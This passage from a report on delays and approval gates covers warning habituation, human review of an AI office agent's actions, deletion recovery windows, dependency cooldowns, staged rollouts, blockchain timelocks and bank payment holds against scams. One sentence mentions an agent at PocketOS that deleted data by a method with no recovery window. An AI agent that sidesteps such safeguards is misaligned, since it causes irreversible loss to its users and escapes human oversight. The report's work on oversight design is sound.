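A ten-second pause is also too short to prevent many regrets. One survey respondent accidentally uploaded a private video along with a video of her daughter's first steps, and found out from the comments the next day. Others regretted a post only after a parent or an employer reacted to it. In the model's terms, *m* for these posts was close to zero until somebody else saw them, and by then the posts had already committed.

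### Habituation to repeated warnings

Some of Wang and colleagues' users began to ignore the new features within days. Psychologists call this *habituation*. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) defines it in security research as people responding less to notifications after seeing them often. The paper adds that most studies find people dismiss security notices more often than they should. Habituation is one explanation, but people may also misunderstand the warning.

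Habituation to warnings can start very early. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they looked at security warnings. Their neural response was weaker the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with each repetition. The decline was slower when the warnings changed their appearance.

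Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) cites research showing that people who have got used to one message respond less to new ones that look similar. This is a serious problem for an agent's reviewer, because approval prompts usually share one design. A clerk who approves fifty routine payments a day is also learning to dismiss the prompt for a payment to a new account. This may also be why the testers of Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

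Green and colleagues' result is a counterexample, since their screen kept most of its effect for two years. This may be because it showed a different patient each time, so a clinician never saw exactly the same screen twice. The 2.5-second delay may also have helped, because clinicians who had learned to click without reading still had to wait. Wang and colleagues' timer had a button for skipping the wait, and they worried that making it more prominent would teach users to press it without thinking.

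These findings favour showing fewer prompts and giving the rare, important ones a different design. A prompt for a new account number could have its own colour and layout and stay locked for a few seconds, while routine payments go through the cancellation window with a plain notice. If every prompt has the special colour and the lock, that design will soon look routine too.

### Checking an agent's work instead of one's own

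Clinicians who order a drug already know which patient they mean. During the pause, they only have to compare that patient's name with the one on the screen, so they can see a mistake in a second or two.

A manager reviewing the office agent's payment may not know the correct account number. The agent chose the number, perhaps from a forged invoice, and a few more seconds looking at the same screen would not help the manager tell whether it is right. The hospital results should therefore apply best to errors that the reviewer can recognise unaided, such as a payment to a supplier the firm has never used or an email addressed to the wrong colleague.

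Gould and colleagues' experiment is closer to reviewing an agent's work, because software had introduced the errors and the students had to find them. The pause worked because the correct number was on the screen next to the altered one. The hospital pharmacists also caught other people's errors, but they were trained to recognise a sensible prescription and could check the patient's record themselves.

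The time needed to prevent an error also depends on how often errors occur. Hospital clinicians placed fewer than one order in a thousand on the wrong patient, or about two in a thousand in the emergency departments. If an agent makes mistakes more often than that, the 1.5 hours of checking per prevented error would shrink in proportion. If it hardly ever makes them, its reviewer sees even longer runs of correct prompts than the clinicians did.

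## Delays of hours and days in software operations

A wait of hours or days is useful when it lets information arrive from somewhere other than the confirmation prompt. For example, a manager who cannot tell from the screen whether an account number is right may know by the next day because a colleague has phoned the supplier. Software companies use such waits when they delete data, install other people's updates, release their own changes, and alter programs that hold money. The evidence concerns people and ordinary software, not AI agents.

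### Recovery windows for deletions

Cloud providers often delete data in two steps. In a *soft delete*, the data disappears from view but stays in storage for a set period, during which the customer can restore it. Encryption keys need similar protection, because destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including backups. AWS has long required customers to schedule a key's destruction seven to 30 days ahead.

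AWS also stops the key from working during the wait. If a program still needs the key, the program fails, someone investigates, and the customer can cancel the destruction. Soft deletion works the same way, since anyone who still uses the data will find it missing. People can therefore discover that a key or folder is still needed even if nobody remembers what it was for.

A waiting period before deletion catches only the uses that fall within it. If a company needs a key on one day a year, to open an archive for its auditors, there is about a one in twelve chance that the day falls within a 30-day wait. A firm could hide the office agent's 12,000 old customer records for a month and see who asks for them, but a longer wait would be safer if the records are needed mainly at the end of the tax year.

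A window also protects data only from deletions that go through it, as PocketOS found when an agent used a deletion method without one. In May 2024, the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost a large part of its computing system in a deletion that bypassed Google's usual safeguards. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the deletion removed one of UniSuper's several private clouds, not its whole account.

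In early 2023, Google staff set up UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool defaulted to a one-year term followed by automatic deletion, so the private cloud was deleted a year later. Google would have notified UniSuper first if UniSuper had requested the deletion, but it sent no notice because the deletion resulted from the blank field.

The wait had lasted a year, far longer than any recovery window, but it was useless because nobody knew it was running. The private cloud also spanned two zones, which protects against a local failure but not against a command that deletes it in both.

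Google and UniSuper staff worked around the clock for several days to restore the system. They relied on backups in a separate Google storage service, which the deletion had not affected, and on backup software from another company. In a joint statement issued during the recovery, the two organisations called the sequence of events unprecedented (UniSuper, 2024). Google has since retired the tool, checked its other private clouds for the same setting, and corrected the behaviour that scheduled the deletion.

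An agent's runtime could fail in the same way if it starts the waiting period for a deletion but sends a notice only when a person requested the deletion. It should send a notice for every pending deletion, whoever or whatever caused it.

### Waiting before installing new software

Most programs contain *dependencies*, packages of code that other people wrote and published in a public registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Tools like GitHub's Dependabot check for new versions and propose updates automatically. If an attacker steals a maintainer's login and publishes a malicious version, these tools can spread it within minutes.

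In November 2025, the engineer William Woodruff proposed a *dependency cooldown*, a rule that tools ignore a new version of a dependency until it has been public for a minimum time. The delay gives people time to discover an attack before the version is installed. Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. A 14-day wait would have avoided all but one, according to a passage that *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes and disputes.

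Two later counts used different samples. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* (daniakash.pages.dev) covers 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages.

| Count | Sample | Wait | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
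| Woodruff | 10 attacks | 7 days | 8 |
| Woodruff | The same | 14 days | 9 |
| daniakash.pages.dev | 21 incidents | 7 days | 11, and 2 in part |
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 malicious releases | 1 day | 36 |
| Santos-Grueiro | The same | 7 days | 40 |

The success rates differ mainly because the samples contain different kinds of attack. Five of the 21 incidents did not involve malicious releases in a package registry. One of these was the SolarWinds breach, in which attackers altered a company's own build process. The wait would have fully avoided 11 of the other 16. Santos-Grueiro counted only the type of attack that cooldowns suit best. The malicious releases in that sample stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days.

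Like the hospital records, all three counts cover only problems that somebody noticed. They are good evidence that a wait of a few days is enough to prevent attacks that are discovered quickly, but they do not measure the share of all attacks that a wait would prevent.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had turned on a cooldown, and none had abandoned it entirely. Among projects that set a general delay, 64% initially chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions motivated purely by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated configuration checker.

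Dependabot's default became a three-day wait in July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* argues that three days is long enough to outlast most of these attacks without delaying updates more than necessary. It cites a review of 21 incidents that appears to be the one described above, so it adds little independent evidence. The review does support a wait shorter than a week, because eight of the 11 attacks that a week would have stopped were over within about two days.

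Other tools use delays of very different lengths. The pnpm figure below comes from Santos-Grueiro, and the other figures come from *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

| Tool | Default wait | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, for automatic updates to extensions | 2 hours | Manual updates and some trusted publishers skip it |
| pnpm 11 and later, a JavaScript package installer | 1 day | Installs a newer version if no older one fits |
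| Dependabot | 3 days | Security updates skip it |
| Snyk, for automatic upgrade requests | 21 days | Customers cannot change it |

Small details can make a cooldown ineffective. One project in Tanaka and colleagues' data had written `default: 4` where Dependabot requires `default-days: 4`. Dependabot treated the missing setting as zero days, so it delayed nothing, even though the file appeared to set a four-day wait. By default, pnpm also allows a version that is still within the waiting period when no older version meets the request. A user who wants the wait to hold in every case has to set it explicitly.

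A waiting period can start at the wrong moment. For one type of dependency, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying code change instead of the release date. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day check immediately. The wait for an agent's action should start when the reviewer can first see the final version, not when the agent starts drafting it.

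### If everybody waits

During a cooldown, security companies and researchers scan new releases for attacks, and people who install without waiting may notice that something is wrong. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that the scheme relies on these early installers, who become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone else. If they all adopted a cooldown too, they would stop finding problems, and the wait would only postpone the harm.

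Woodruff answers that scanners can examine a release without anyone installing it, because it is public while everyone waits. GitHub published more than 6,500 notices of malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. That volume suggests systematic searching as well as complaints from victims, but GitHub does not break the total down by who found each package. The three counts cannot settle the dispute either, because they record how long attacks lasted and not who found them.

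In the model of the wait, a median discovery time of 3.1 hours corresponds to a discovery rate of about 0.22 an hour. If people who installed early accounted for nine-tenths of that rate (an invented share) and all of them began to wait, scanners alone would find malicious releases at a rate of 0.022 an hour. The chance that a malicious release went undetected throughout the wait would then be 58% for one day, 20% for three days and 2% for seven.

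The free-rider objection is therefore serious for short waits but weaker for a week-long wait, provided scanners find at least some of these attacks on their own. However, assuming a steady rate makes longer waits look better than they are. At the full rate of 0.22 an hour, fewer than one release in 100 should have survived a day, but at least four of Santos-Grueiro's 41 did. Some attacks are harder to spot, and more time helps less with those.

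Attackers can also adapt to delays. insanitybit points out that the attacks in Woodruff's count took place when attackers expected quick updates, and that nobody knows how long they would have lasted if most people had waited. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* says patient attackers may keep their code dormant until the wait ends. Scanners can examine dormant code, but they detect only signs that somebody has written a rule for.

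Better evidence should come soon. All the attacks in the three counts predate Dependabot's new default, and Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that Dependabot accounts for more than 65% of automated dependency management on GitHub. If malicious releases now stay available much longer than they did in 2025, early installers were responsible for much of the detection.

A firm that uses an agent can look for some of the problems itself instead of relying on other people's losses to reveal them. If an office agent's payment is held overnight, for example, a person or a program has to check the account number that night.

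### Security fixes that arrive late

New versions also repair security holes, and a cooldown delays those repairs. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), a commentary on Woodruff's proposal, acknowledges that once a hole is public, every hour of waiting gives attackers another hour to use it. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, by alexsavio, adds that some faults take much longer to discover than others. A wait long enough to expose a stolen login may not reveal an ordinary bug.

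The usual remedy is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot proposes these fixes immediately and overrides the waiting periods of two JavaScript installers, which would otherwise block the update. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the version in use has a known security problem. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, has an experimental waiting period that users can bypass by requesting the new version by number, and it saves that choice in the project's records.

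Attackers can exploit an exemption. insanitybit describes how an attacker could publish a malicious version of a package and then report a security hole in the previous one, so that people hurry to install the "fix". An exemption is therefore safer if it depends on a report that someone other than the package's publisher has checked.

Genuine fixes can also look like attacks, because people in a hurry often skip the normal process. Apart from its cooldown, pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Evidence can weaken in this way when an attacker publishes with a stolen login. In July 2023, a maintainer of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, fixed a security hole in an older version and published the fix by hand. The release lacked the usual record of where it was built, so pnpm's rule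 blocks it as a possible takeover.

Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages with this rule turned on. Sixteen installs failed, 14 of them because they needed that one fix. Among public projects that use the rule, 994 have written an exception. Exempting a single version is fairly safe, because someone can review that version first. But 290 projects exempt whole packages, which would also let in a later release by an attacker.

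An office agent that handles payments may receive a message such as "Pay today or we lose the contract." This may be true, but a fraudster would write the same thing. The agent's claim that a payment is urgent should therefore not shorten the wait, but confirming the urgency by calling the supplier on a known number could.

### Approval before publication

With a cooldown, each user waits to install a release that is already public. npm now also offers *staged publishing*, which puts the wait before publication. An automated build uploads the new version to a holding area, and the version becomes public only when a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. npm's *Staged publishing* describes this process, which is an approval gate at the receiving service.

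According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a project can prevent its build system from bypassing maintainer approval by limiting it to staging. npm then rejects any attempt by that system to publish directly. GitHub recommends that the maintainer approve from a trusted device.

The maintainer of nuqs, a JavaScript package, had a staged version in the holding area for a month, according to the project's *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*. The project's earlier process did not suit such long waits because GitHub bills for the time an automated process runs, even while it waits for an answer. The new process stages the version, drafts the release notes and stops. A separate step finishes the release after someone has checked it. An agent can likewise stop running while its prepared action waits for approval.

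Under staged publishing, only the project's own maintainers check a release before it goes out. They know the code but may approve their own releases out of habit. Staged publishing also cannot help if an attacker has taken over both a maintainer's account and the second proof of identity. In Santos-Grueiro's data, a related setting that refuses uploads made with a stored access token would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 they published from a maintainer's account.

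### Staged rollouts

A company that releases its own software can send a change to a small group first, watch what happens, and then send it to everyone else. The small first release is called a *canary*, each larger group is a *ring*, and the time between them is *bake time*. Monitoring is mostly automatic, because each machine reports crashes and slowdowns to the company.

The security firm CrowdStrike released its main software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike (2024). But it sent small files describing new kinds of attack to customers' machines immediately. iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates* reports that customers had no control over these files.

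On 19 July 2024, one of these files was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million Windows devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that required the software to examine a 21st piece of information. The software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its list. An automated check had passed the file because the check was also designed for 21 items. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble because none used the 21st item.

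CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and added checks for it. These steps prevent that fault from recurring but do little about other unexpected faults, so CrowdStrike also changed how it releases the files. Each new file now goes to a canary group and then to successively larger rings of machines. After each step, the company waits for a period called bake time while it gathers data from the machines, and it withdraws the file if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files.

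If the first stage of the rollout had contained 1% of the affected machines, the same fault would have crashed about 80,000 devices instead of eight million, assuming CrowdStrike noticed it before starting the next stage. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file when machines were failing all over the world, so a first stage of half an hour might not have been long enough.

A small ring works well for a fault that affects every machine and badly for a rare one. If a change breaks a share *f* of machines at random, the chance that at least one machine in a ring of *n* breaks is

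1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a ring of 1,000 machines has less than a 10% chance of including an affected machine, while a ring of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Waiting longer doesn't help if the ring contains no machine of the kind that fails, so the first rings should be varied as well as small.

When a security company releases an update in stages, machines in the last ring remain unprotected against a new attack while the others test the update. Staging is probably still worthwhile in most cases, but this delay explains why CrowdStrike had treated these files differently from its main software.

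When an action can be divided into parts, an agent can do a small part first and wait for problems to appear before continuing. Instead of deleting 12,000 records overnight, an office agent could delete 100 of different kinds and wait a few days for complaints before deleting more. It could pay three suppliers from a batch of 200 and continue once they have confirmed receipt. Any mistake still affects the first records or payments, so this method limits damage but doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't help with a single large payment.

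### Timelocks

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Holders of a service's tokens vote on changes to its program, and a *timelock* makes an approved change wait before it takes effect. The program enforces this wait, so the wait does not depend on an administrator.

When a vote passes, someone submits the change to the timelock, which records a hash of its full content together with the earliest time at which it may run. This puts the change in a public queue. After the wait, someone submits it again, and the timelock runs it only if

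*h*(*a*′) is in the queue and *t*<sub>start</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>end</sub>

where *a*′ is the submitted change, *t* the current time, and *t*<sub>end</sub> the moment when the permission expires. The timelock therefore combines three controls described earlier: a binding to exact content, an enforced wait and an expiry.

Anybody can watch the queue, so users who dislike a change or suspect an attack can withdraw their money before it runs. But few users can read code well enough to notice a fault.

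Compound, a lending service, showed that reviewers can miss a fault during a delay and that the delay itself has drawbacks. Every change to its rules took seven days: two for review, three for voting and two in the timelock, according to BeInCrypto. At the end of September 2021, Proposal 62 took effect after a unanimous vote. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the proposal changed how Compound distributed rewards in its own token, COMP. A bug in the change paid some users far too much.

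The same review, vote and timelock that had failed to catch the bug now delayed the repair. Nobody could stop the payments immediately, because that also required a change to the program. The Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47* notes that users drained more money in the meantime.

CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M bug fixed but two day wait remains* puts the loss by 1 October at $70 million, while *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) puts it at more than $90 million. By 3 October, Compound had lost 354,000 COMP, worth more than $110 million, out of 490,000 at risk, according to its founder, Robert Leshner. He publicly asked recipients to return the money and threatened those who did not. Recipients had returned 117,000 COMP by 3 October, about a third of the amount lost.

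The first proposed repair, Proposal 63, would have temporarily switched off the rewards, but Compound records that it was cancelled on 6 October. Proposal 64, which fixed the bug and let unaffected users keep collecting rewards, passed by 1,037,107 votes to none and took effect on 8 October. The wait may have helped people find a less disruptive repair, but they could have done that just as well with the payments paused.

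A service can add a faster route for emergencies, as Beanstalk, another blockchain service, did. A two-thirds majority could put a proposal into effect after one day instead of waiting for the full voting period. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over the service's funds, then waited a day. In a single transaction, the attacker took out a *flash loan*, which must be repaid within the transaction that issues it, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, executed the proposal and took the funds.

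The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody stopped it. The attacker gained a voting majority only at the moment of the theft. That majority would have been a far clearer warning, and a delay between the vote and the execution, like the two days in Compound's timelock, would have given people time to react to it.

A service can let a few trusted people pause it immediately while every other change still has to wait. This would let it stop payments quickly, as Compound needed to, without also allowing payments to be made quickly, as Beanstalk did. Someone could misuse the pause, but the harm would usually be an interruption that the service can end rather than a loss of its funds.

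Under the same rule, any clerk could freeze all of the office agent's outgoing payments immediately, without giving a reason first. Releasing a payment before its wait is over would take two people. The freeze would need a limit or a regular review, since missing a tax payment or payroll can do serious harm too.

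## What delays on bank transfers have achieved

A bank can freeze a payment only before the money leaves. Most transfers now leave at once, so the customer's tap on a phone is both the prepare step and the commit. Before 2008, an ordinary online transfer between British banks took about three working days, which left some time to stop it. Faster Payments, which replaced those transfers, routinely moves money in less than a second, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

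Criminals exploit this speed in *authorised push payment* (APP) scams. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines these as fraud in which someone tricks a person into sending money to a fraudster posing as a genuine payee. The fraudster might claim to be a police officer, a lover or an investment firm. Checks on the payer's identity don't help, because the real customer logs in and approves the payment. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

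Stolen money is difficult to recover once it has been sent. UK Finance found that it commonly starts to move on within several minutes to two hours, and that bots sometimes split it into smaller sums. It usually goes first to a *mule account*, whose owner passes it on for the criminals, often unwittingly. In the year from October 2024, the banks that had sent the payments recovered 16% of the value of claims that qualified for reimbursement, and recovered at least some money in 28% of cases. A recall is therefore a poor compensating action. Victims often get more than this back, but most of it comes from the banks rather than the criminals.

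### Four ways to add a delay

A bank can hold just the payments that look suspicious, or it can delay every payment to a new payee or from a newly registered phone. It can also let small payments through at once and make customers wait before they can raise their limit. In *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance*, the computer scientist Tyler Moore (2025) proposes letting customers choose a delay for themselves before any fraudster contacts them.

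| Design | What starts the wait | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on a suspicious payment | The bank suspects fraud | Britain, up to the fourth business day | The bank has to spot the scam |
| Delay for a new payee or device | The customer pays someone new or registers a phone | Singapore, 12 hours for a new security token | It delays many honest customers |
| Delay before a higher limit | The customer asks to send more | The Netherlands, four hours | Payments below the limit still go at once |
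| Delay chosen in advance | The payment exceeds an amount the customer set earlier | Moore's proposal | Few people may sign up |

Delaying every payment to a new payee would affect at least 50 times as many payments as holding only those that trigger a fraud alert. UK Finance estimated that about 10% of British payments go to new payees, while between 0.04% and 0.2% trigger banks' fraud alerts.

### Britain's power to hold a payment

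British banks normally have to deliver or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have allowed them to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after it was ordered. A suspicious payment ordered on a Friday can therefore wait until the following Thursday.

By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud or acted dishonestly. It must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what they need to do, unless doing so would be unlawful. The bank may delay the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or someone else who can help it decide. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) adds that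 banks cannot use the power against whole categories of payments.

While considering the change, the Treasury asked UK Finance for any analysis of how the length of a delay affects fraud prevention. UK Finance replied with figures, mostly from single banks, on how long banks took to settle suspicious cases. One bank, which was already willing to hold payments past the next business day, resolved 92% of confirmed scams on the day of the alert, 2% on the next business day and about 5% later.

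Another bank never held payments that long. It resolved 62% of its alerts in time and reversed the other payments. Customers then resubmitted 8% of the total, and the bank never learned what happened to the remaining 30%. Those customers may have changed their minds or paid the fraudster through a different bank.

These figures are a reason to let banks hold a few payments for more than a day, but they don't show that three extra days would prevent more fraud than two, or less than ten. UK Finance came closest to justifying three days when it cited the time the police need. Under the Banking Protocol, officers visit customers who may be falling for a scam, and the version for online and telephone banking gives officers 72 hours to respond. Some banks had refused to use this version because the law didn't let them hold a payment that long.

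The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the Treasury's impact assessment, said the Treasury could have discussed alternatives to the three extra days. It rated the plan for monitoring the results "weak".

### What changes a victim's mind

Waiting gives victims time to notice a scam, but many need far more time than a bank can offer. UK Finance reported the average time customers of one large bank took to report each of three kinds of scam in 2021. The table shows estimates of how many victims would notice during a wait if nobody contacted them, based on those averages and the steady-rate model used earlier for reviewers.

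| Kind of scam | Average time to report | Notice within 4 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster poses as police or bank staff | 5.6 days | 3% | 16% | 51% |
| Other impersonation | 7.7 days | 2% | 12% | 40% |
| Investment | 53.4 days | 0.3% | 2% | 7% |

The percentages are rough. Victims may realise the truth some time before they report it, and victims of phone scams may stop believing the caller as soon as the call ends. But some victims become suspicious only because the money has gone. UK Finance says that two-thirds of investment scams go unreported for at least 30 days, until the first monthly return fails to arrive. These victims would not get that warning sign while their payment was still on hold.

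The effect of the British hold therefore depends on what people do while it lasts. UK Finance describes a customer who insisted on making an investment after his bank questioned it. When a police officer came to his home, he was hostile and still wanted to pay. His wife, who had known nothing about the investment, asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be visiting. After the second visit, the customer accepted that the investment was a scam and thanked the bank.

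In another case, an 82-year-old woman tried to send £475,000 to a man she had befriended. When her bank refused, she kept suggesting other ways to pay, and asked it to return the money to her investment bank so she could send it from there. Her family eventually persuaded her to stop, after the police visited.

Even repeated blocks on her account and a police visit to her branch did not stop a woman of 76 from losing £262,000 in a bitcoin scam. She went to the branch each time to have the block removed. Her bank believed that the law did not allow it to hold the money any longer, but another three days might not have changed her mind.

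### The Dutch four-hour wait

In 2023, Dutch banks lowered their limits on online transfers, typically from €50,000 to €5,000. Customers could raise the limit again, but the increase took effect only after four hours. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, reports that losses to criminals posing as bank staff fell by almost 50% and attributes the fall to this control. BioCatch has a commercial interest in stronger controls and doesn't give the underlying figures, so the number needs confirmation from the Dutch banks or central bank.

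Even if the number is right, the wait may not be the cause. A victim who sends €5,000 instead of €50,000 loses 90% less, even without noticing anything during the four hours. BioCatch also mentions that courts were giving these criminals longer sentences. In the table above, only about 3% of such victims would notice within four hours, so if the wait itself had a large effect, it must have worked in some other way, perhaps because the phone call ended or because criminals moved on to easier targets.

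A bank could separate the two effects by giving some customers the lower limit without the wait. The Dutch banks changed both for all customers, so a before-and-after comparison can measure only their combined effect.

### Delays in Asia

Singapore and Malaysia use delays mainly to stop thieves who have taken over an account. In January 2022, after criminals stole money from many bank customers through fake text messages, Singapore told its banks to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital security token on a phone. Later that year, Malaysia's central bank announced a similar cooling-off period for customers registering for online banking or registering a device for the first time.

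A delay is more likely to stop this kind of theft. The account's owner never wanted the payment, so a message saying that someone has registered a new phone gives the owner a reason to object, and the delay leaves time to do so. But both countries introduced other measures in the same package, so a fall in losses would not show how much the delay contributed. Singapore's banks removed clickable links from emails and texts, and Malaysia's had to tighten their fraud detection and stop sending passcodes by text.

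In November 2023, Singapore's banks also introduced Money Lock, which lets customers block digital transfers from part of their savings. Customers soon locked more than S$5.4 billion, according to BioCatch. That shows demand for the feature, but most of the money would presumably never have gone to a fraudster.

From December 2016, China required banks to hold cash-machine transfers to other people's accounts for 24 hours, during which the sender could cancel. The same rules limited each person to one full-service account per bank, which made mule accounts harder to obtain. Either change could have reduced losses. The delay applied only to cash machines, so criminals could tell victims to pay by phone instead.

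In South Korea, someone who receives a transfer of at least one million won has to wait 30 minutes before withdrawing the money from a cash machine. This can help even when the victim has already paid, but only if the victim or a bank raises the alarm within half an hour. In Britain, where victims of bank impersonation take more than five days on average to report it, few would do so in time. Brazil's approach depends less on the victim, because a receiving bank that suspects fraud can block an instant transfer for up to 72 hours.

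India's central bank proposed in 2026 to delay crediting some digital payments. If it introduces the delay in some regions or at some banks first, it could learn more than these other countries did.

### Why Britain's results don't isolate the delay

The most thorough evaluation of measures against authorised push payment (APP) scams comes from Britain, but it covers a policy other than payment delays. Frontier Economics, which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, estimates that losses to these scams over Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Its slides list the law on delayed payments as out of scope.

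Frontier Economics describes in its technical report how closely the policies overlapped. On 7 October 2024, banks became liable for reimbursing most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, split equally between the sending and receiving banks. Banks gained the power to hold payments 23 days later. The regulator had also extended a system that checks the payee's name to more banks in 2023 and 2024, and banks had been improving their fraud detection throughout.

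All the banks came under the reimbursement rule at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Frontier Economics concludes from interviews and differences between banks that the rule was a major cause of the fall. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%, and some did not reduce it at all.

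The reimbursement rule could explain this pattern, because the first group had the most to lose from it, but there are other possible explanations. Firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year, whatever the rules. Sending banks may also have held more payments to the firms with the worst records, which would have reduced the scam money those firms received.

The reimbursement rule may also have worked partly by leading firms to delay payments. One firm said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in a new set of controls, which included a way to hold and release high-risk payments, new detection models, clearer warnings and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm's losses were about half what it had forecast. Since the rule prompted several changes, this result cannot be credited to the rule or to holding payments alone.

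Banks could produce better evidence by randomly holding some of the payments they find hardest to judge until the next business day and others until the fourth. They could then compare how much the customers in each group eventually lost, including through other banks. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the delay power, planned to collect voluntary data on the number, length and outcome of delays and the value of fraud prevented. This would help, but banks hold payments longer in more complicated cases, so a simple comparison of short and long holds would be misleading.

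### Two ways of counting the same scams

Figures for British scam losses also appear to conflict. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported in June 2026 that, according to UK Finance, APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. A month later, the regulator announced the fall of £73 million, which covered much the same period.

UK Finance counts a scam in the year a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it on the day the victim paid. A victim who paid in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025 therefore adds to UK Finance's figure for 2025. UK Finance also includes international payments and businesses' losses.

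To make its comparison fair, Frontier Economics included only losses that victims reported within six months. In 2023, these made up 80% of the value reported. The excluded cases are disproportionately investment scams, which take an average of 18 months to report, according to a firm that represents victims. The Treasury extended the hold mainly for complex frauds such as investment and romance scams. Even an evaluation that covered the longer hold could therefore not yet have measured its effect on many of the cases it was meant to address.

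Some criminals may also have moved to payments that the reimbursement rule does not cover. Consumers' losses from scams that used international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. This £39 million increase is a little over half the size of the domestic fall, although the two figures again cover different dates. Nobody knows how much of the increase the policy caused. The power to hold payments does not cover international transfers either, because it applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom.

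### A delay chosen before the scam

Moore observes that victims are least able to protect themselves once a scam is under way, and therefore proposes that customers set up protection in advance, perhaps when they open an account. They would choose an amount, such as $10,000, above which every payment has to wait, and name a trusted contact. The bank would tell the contact about the payment or, in a stricter version, ask the contact to approve it. The wait could be 24 hours, or as long as 30 days unless the contact confirmed that the payment was genuine.

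The customer must not be able to turn the protection off while a large payment is pending. Changes made at other times would take effect only after a delay. Otherwise the fraudster would tell the victim to change the settings before making the payment.

Moore gives the example of Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist who handed $50,000 in cash to a fraudster less than 12 hours after the first phone call. The caller had persuaded her not to tell anyone, including her husband. A 24-hour wait on large withdrawals would have outlasted the scam, and a message to her husband would have ended her isolation.

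The case of another victim, the retired lawyer Barry Heitin, shows how a criminal could get around the plan. When his financial adviser questioned his withdrawals, the fraudsters told Heitin to move his savings to another brokerage. To prevent this, the protection would have to cover every account with substantial savings, including new ones, or treat a transfer to the customer's own account elsewhere as a large payment.

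Researchers raised several further objections when Moore presented the idea at a workshop in March 2025:

- An abusive partner could insist on being the trusted contact, then stop the victim from withdrawing enough money to leave.
- The contact might be unreachable. Susan Landau had once needed to move a large sum at short notice, while her sister-in-law was travelling in Patagonia.
- Older customers might take the protection as a loss of freedom or a suggestion that they were senile.
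- Some victims want to pay even after the police have told them that it is a scam, and would try to remove anyone who stood in their way.

Moore suggested keeping the threshold high enough for ordinary needs and letting customers name a company instead of a relative. A company would probably be better than most relatives at recognizing scams and would be easier to reach, but somebody would have to pay it. Others proposed choosing at random among several contacts, or keeping the contacts' identities hidden from one another. Having more contacts would make it harder for one abuser to block every payment, provided any one contact could approve a payment.

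Nobody has tested the scheme, and Landau wanted data on the problem and on what banks already do before anyone introduced it. Moore's figures from the FBI suggest that it would work much better against some scams than others. From 2021 to 2023, Americans reported about 150,000 payment scams a year, with an average loss of $34,154. Extortion made up 28% of these reports but little more than 1% of the money lost. Its average loss was only $1,490, so a $10,000 threshold would miss most extortion cases.

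### Waiting it out and splitting payments

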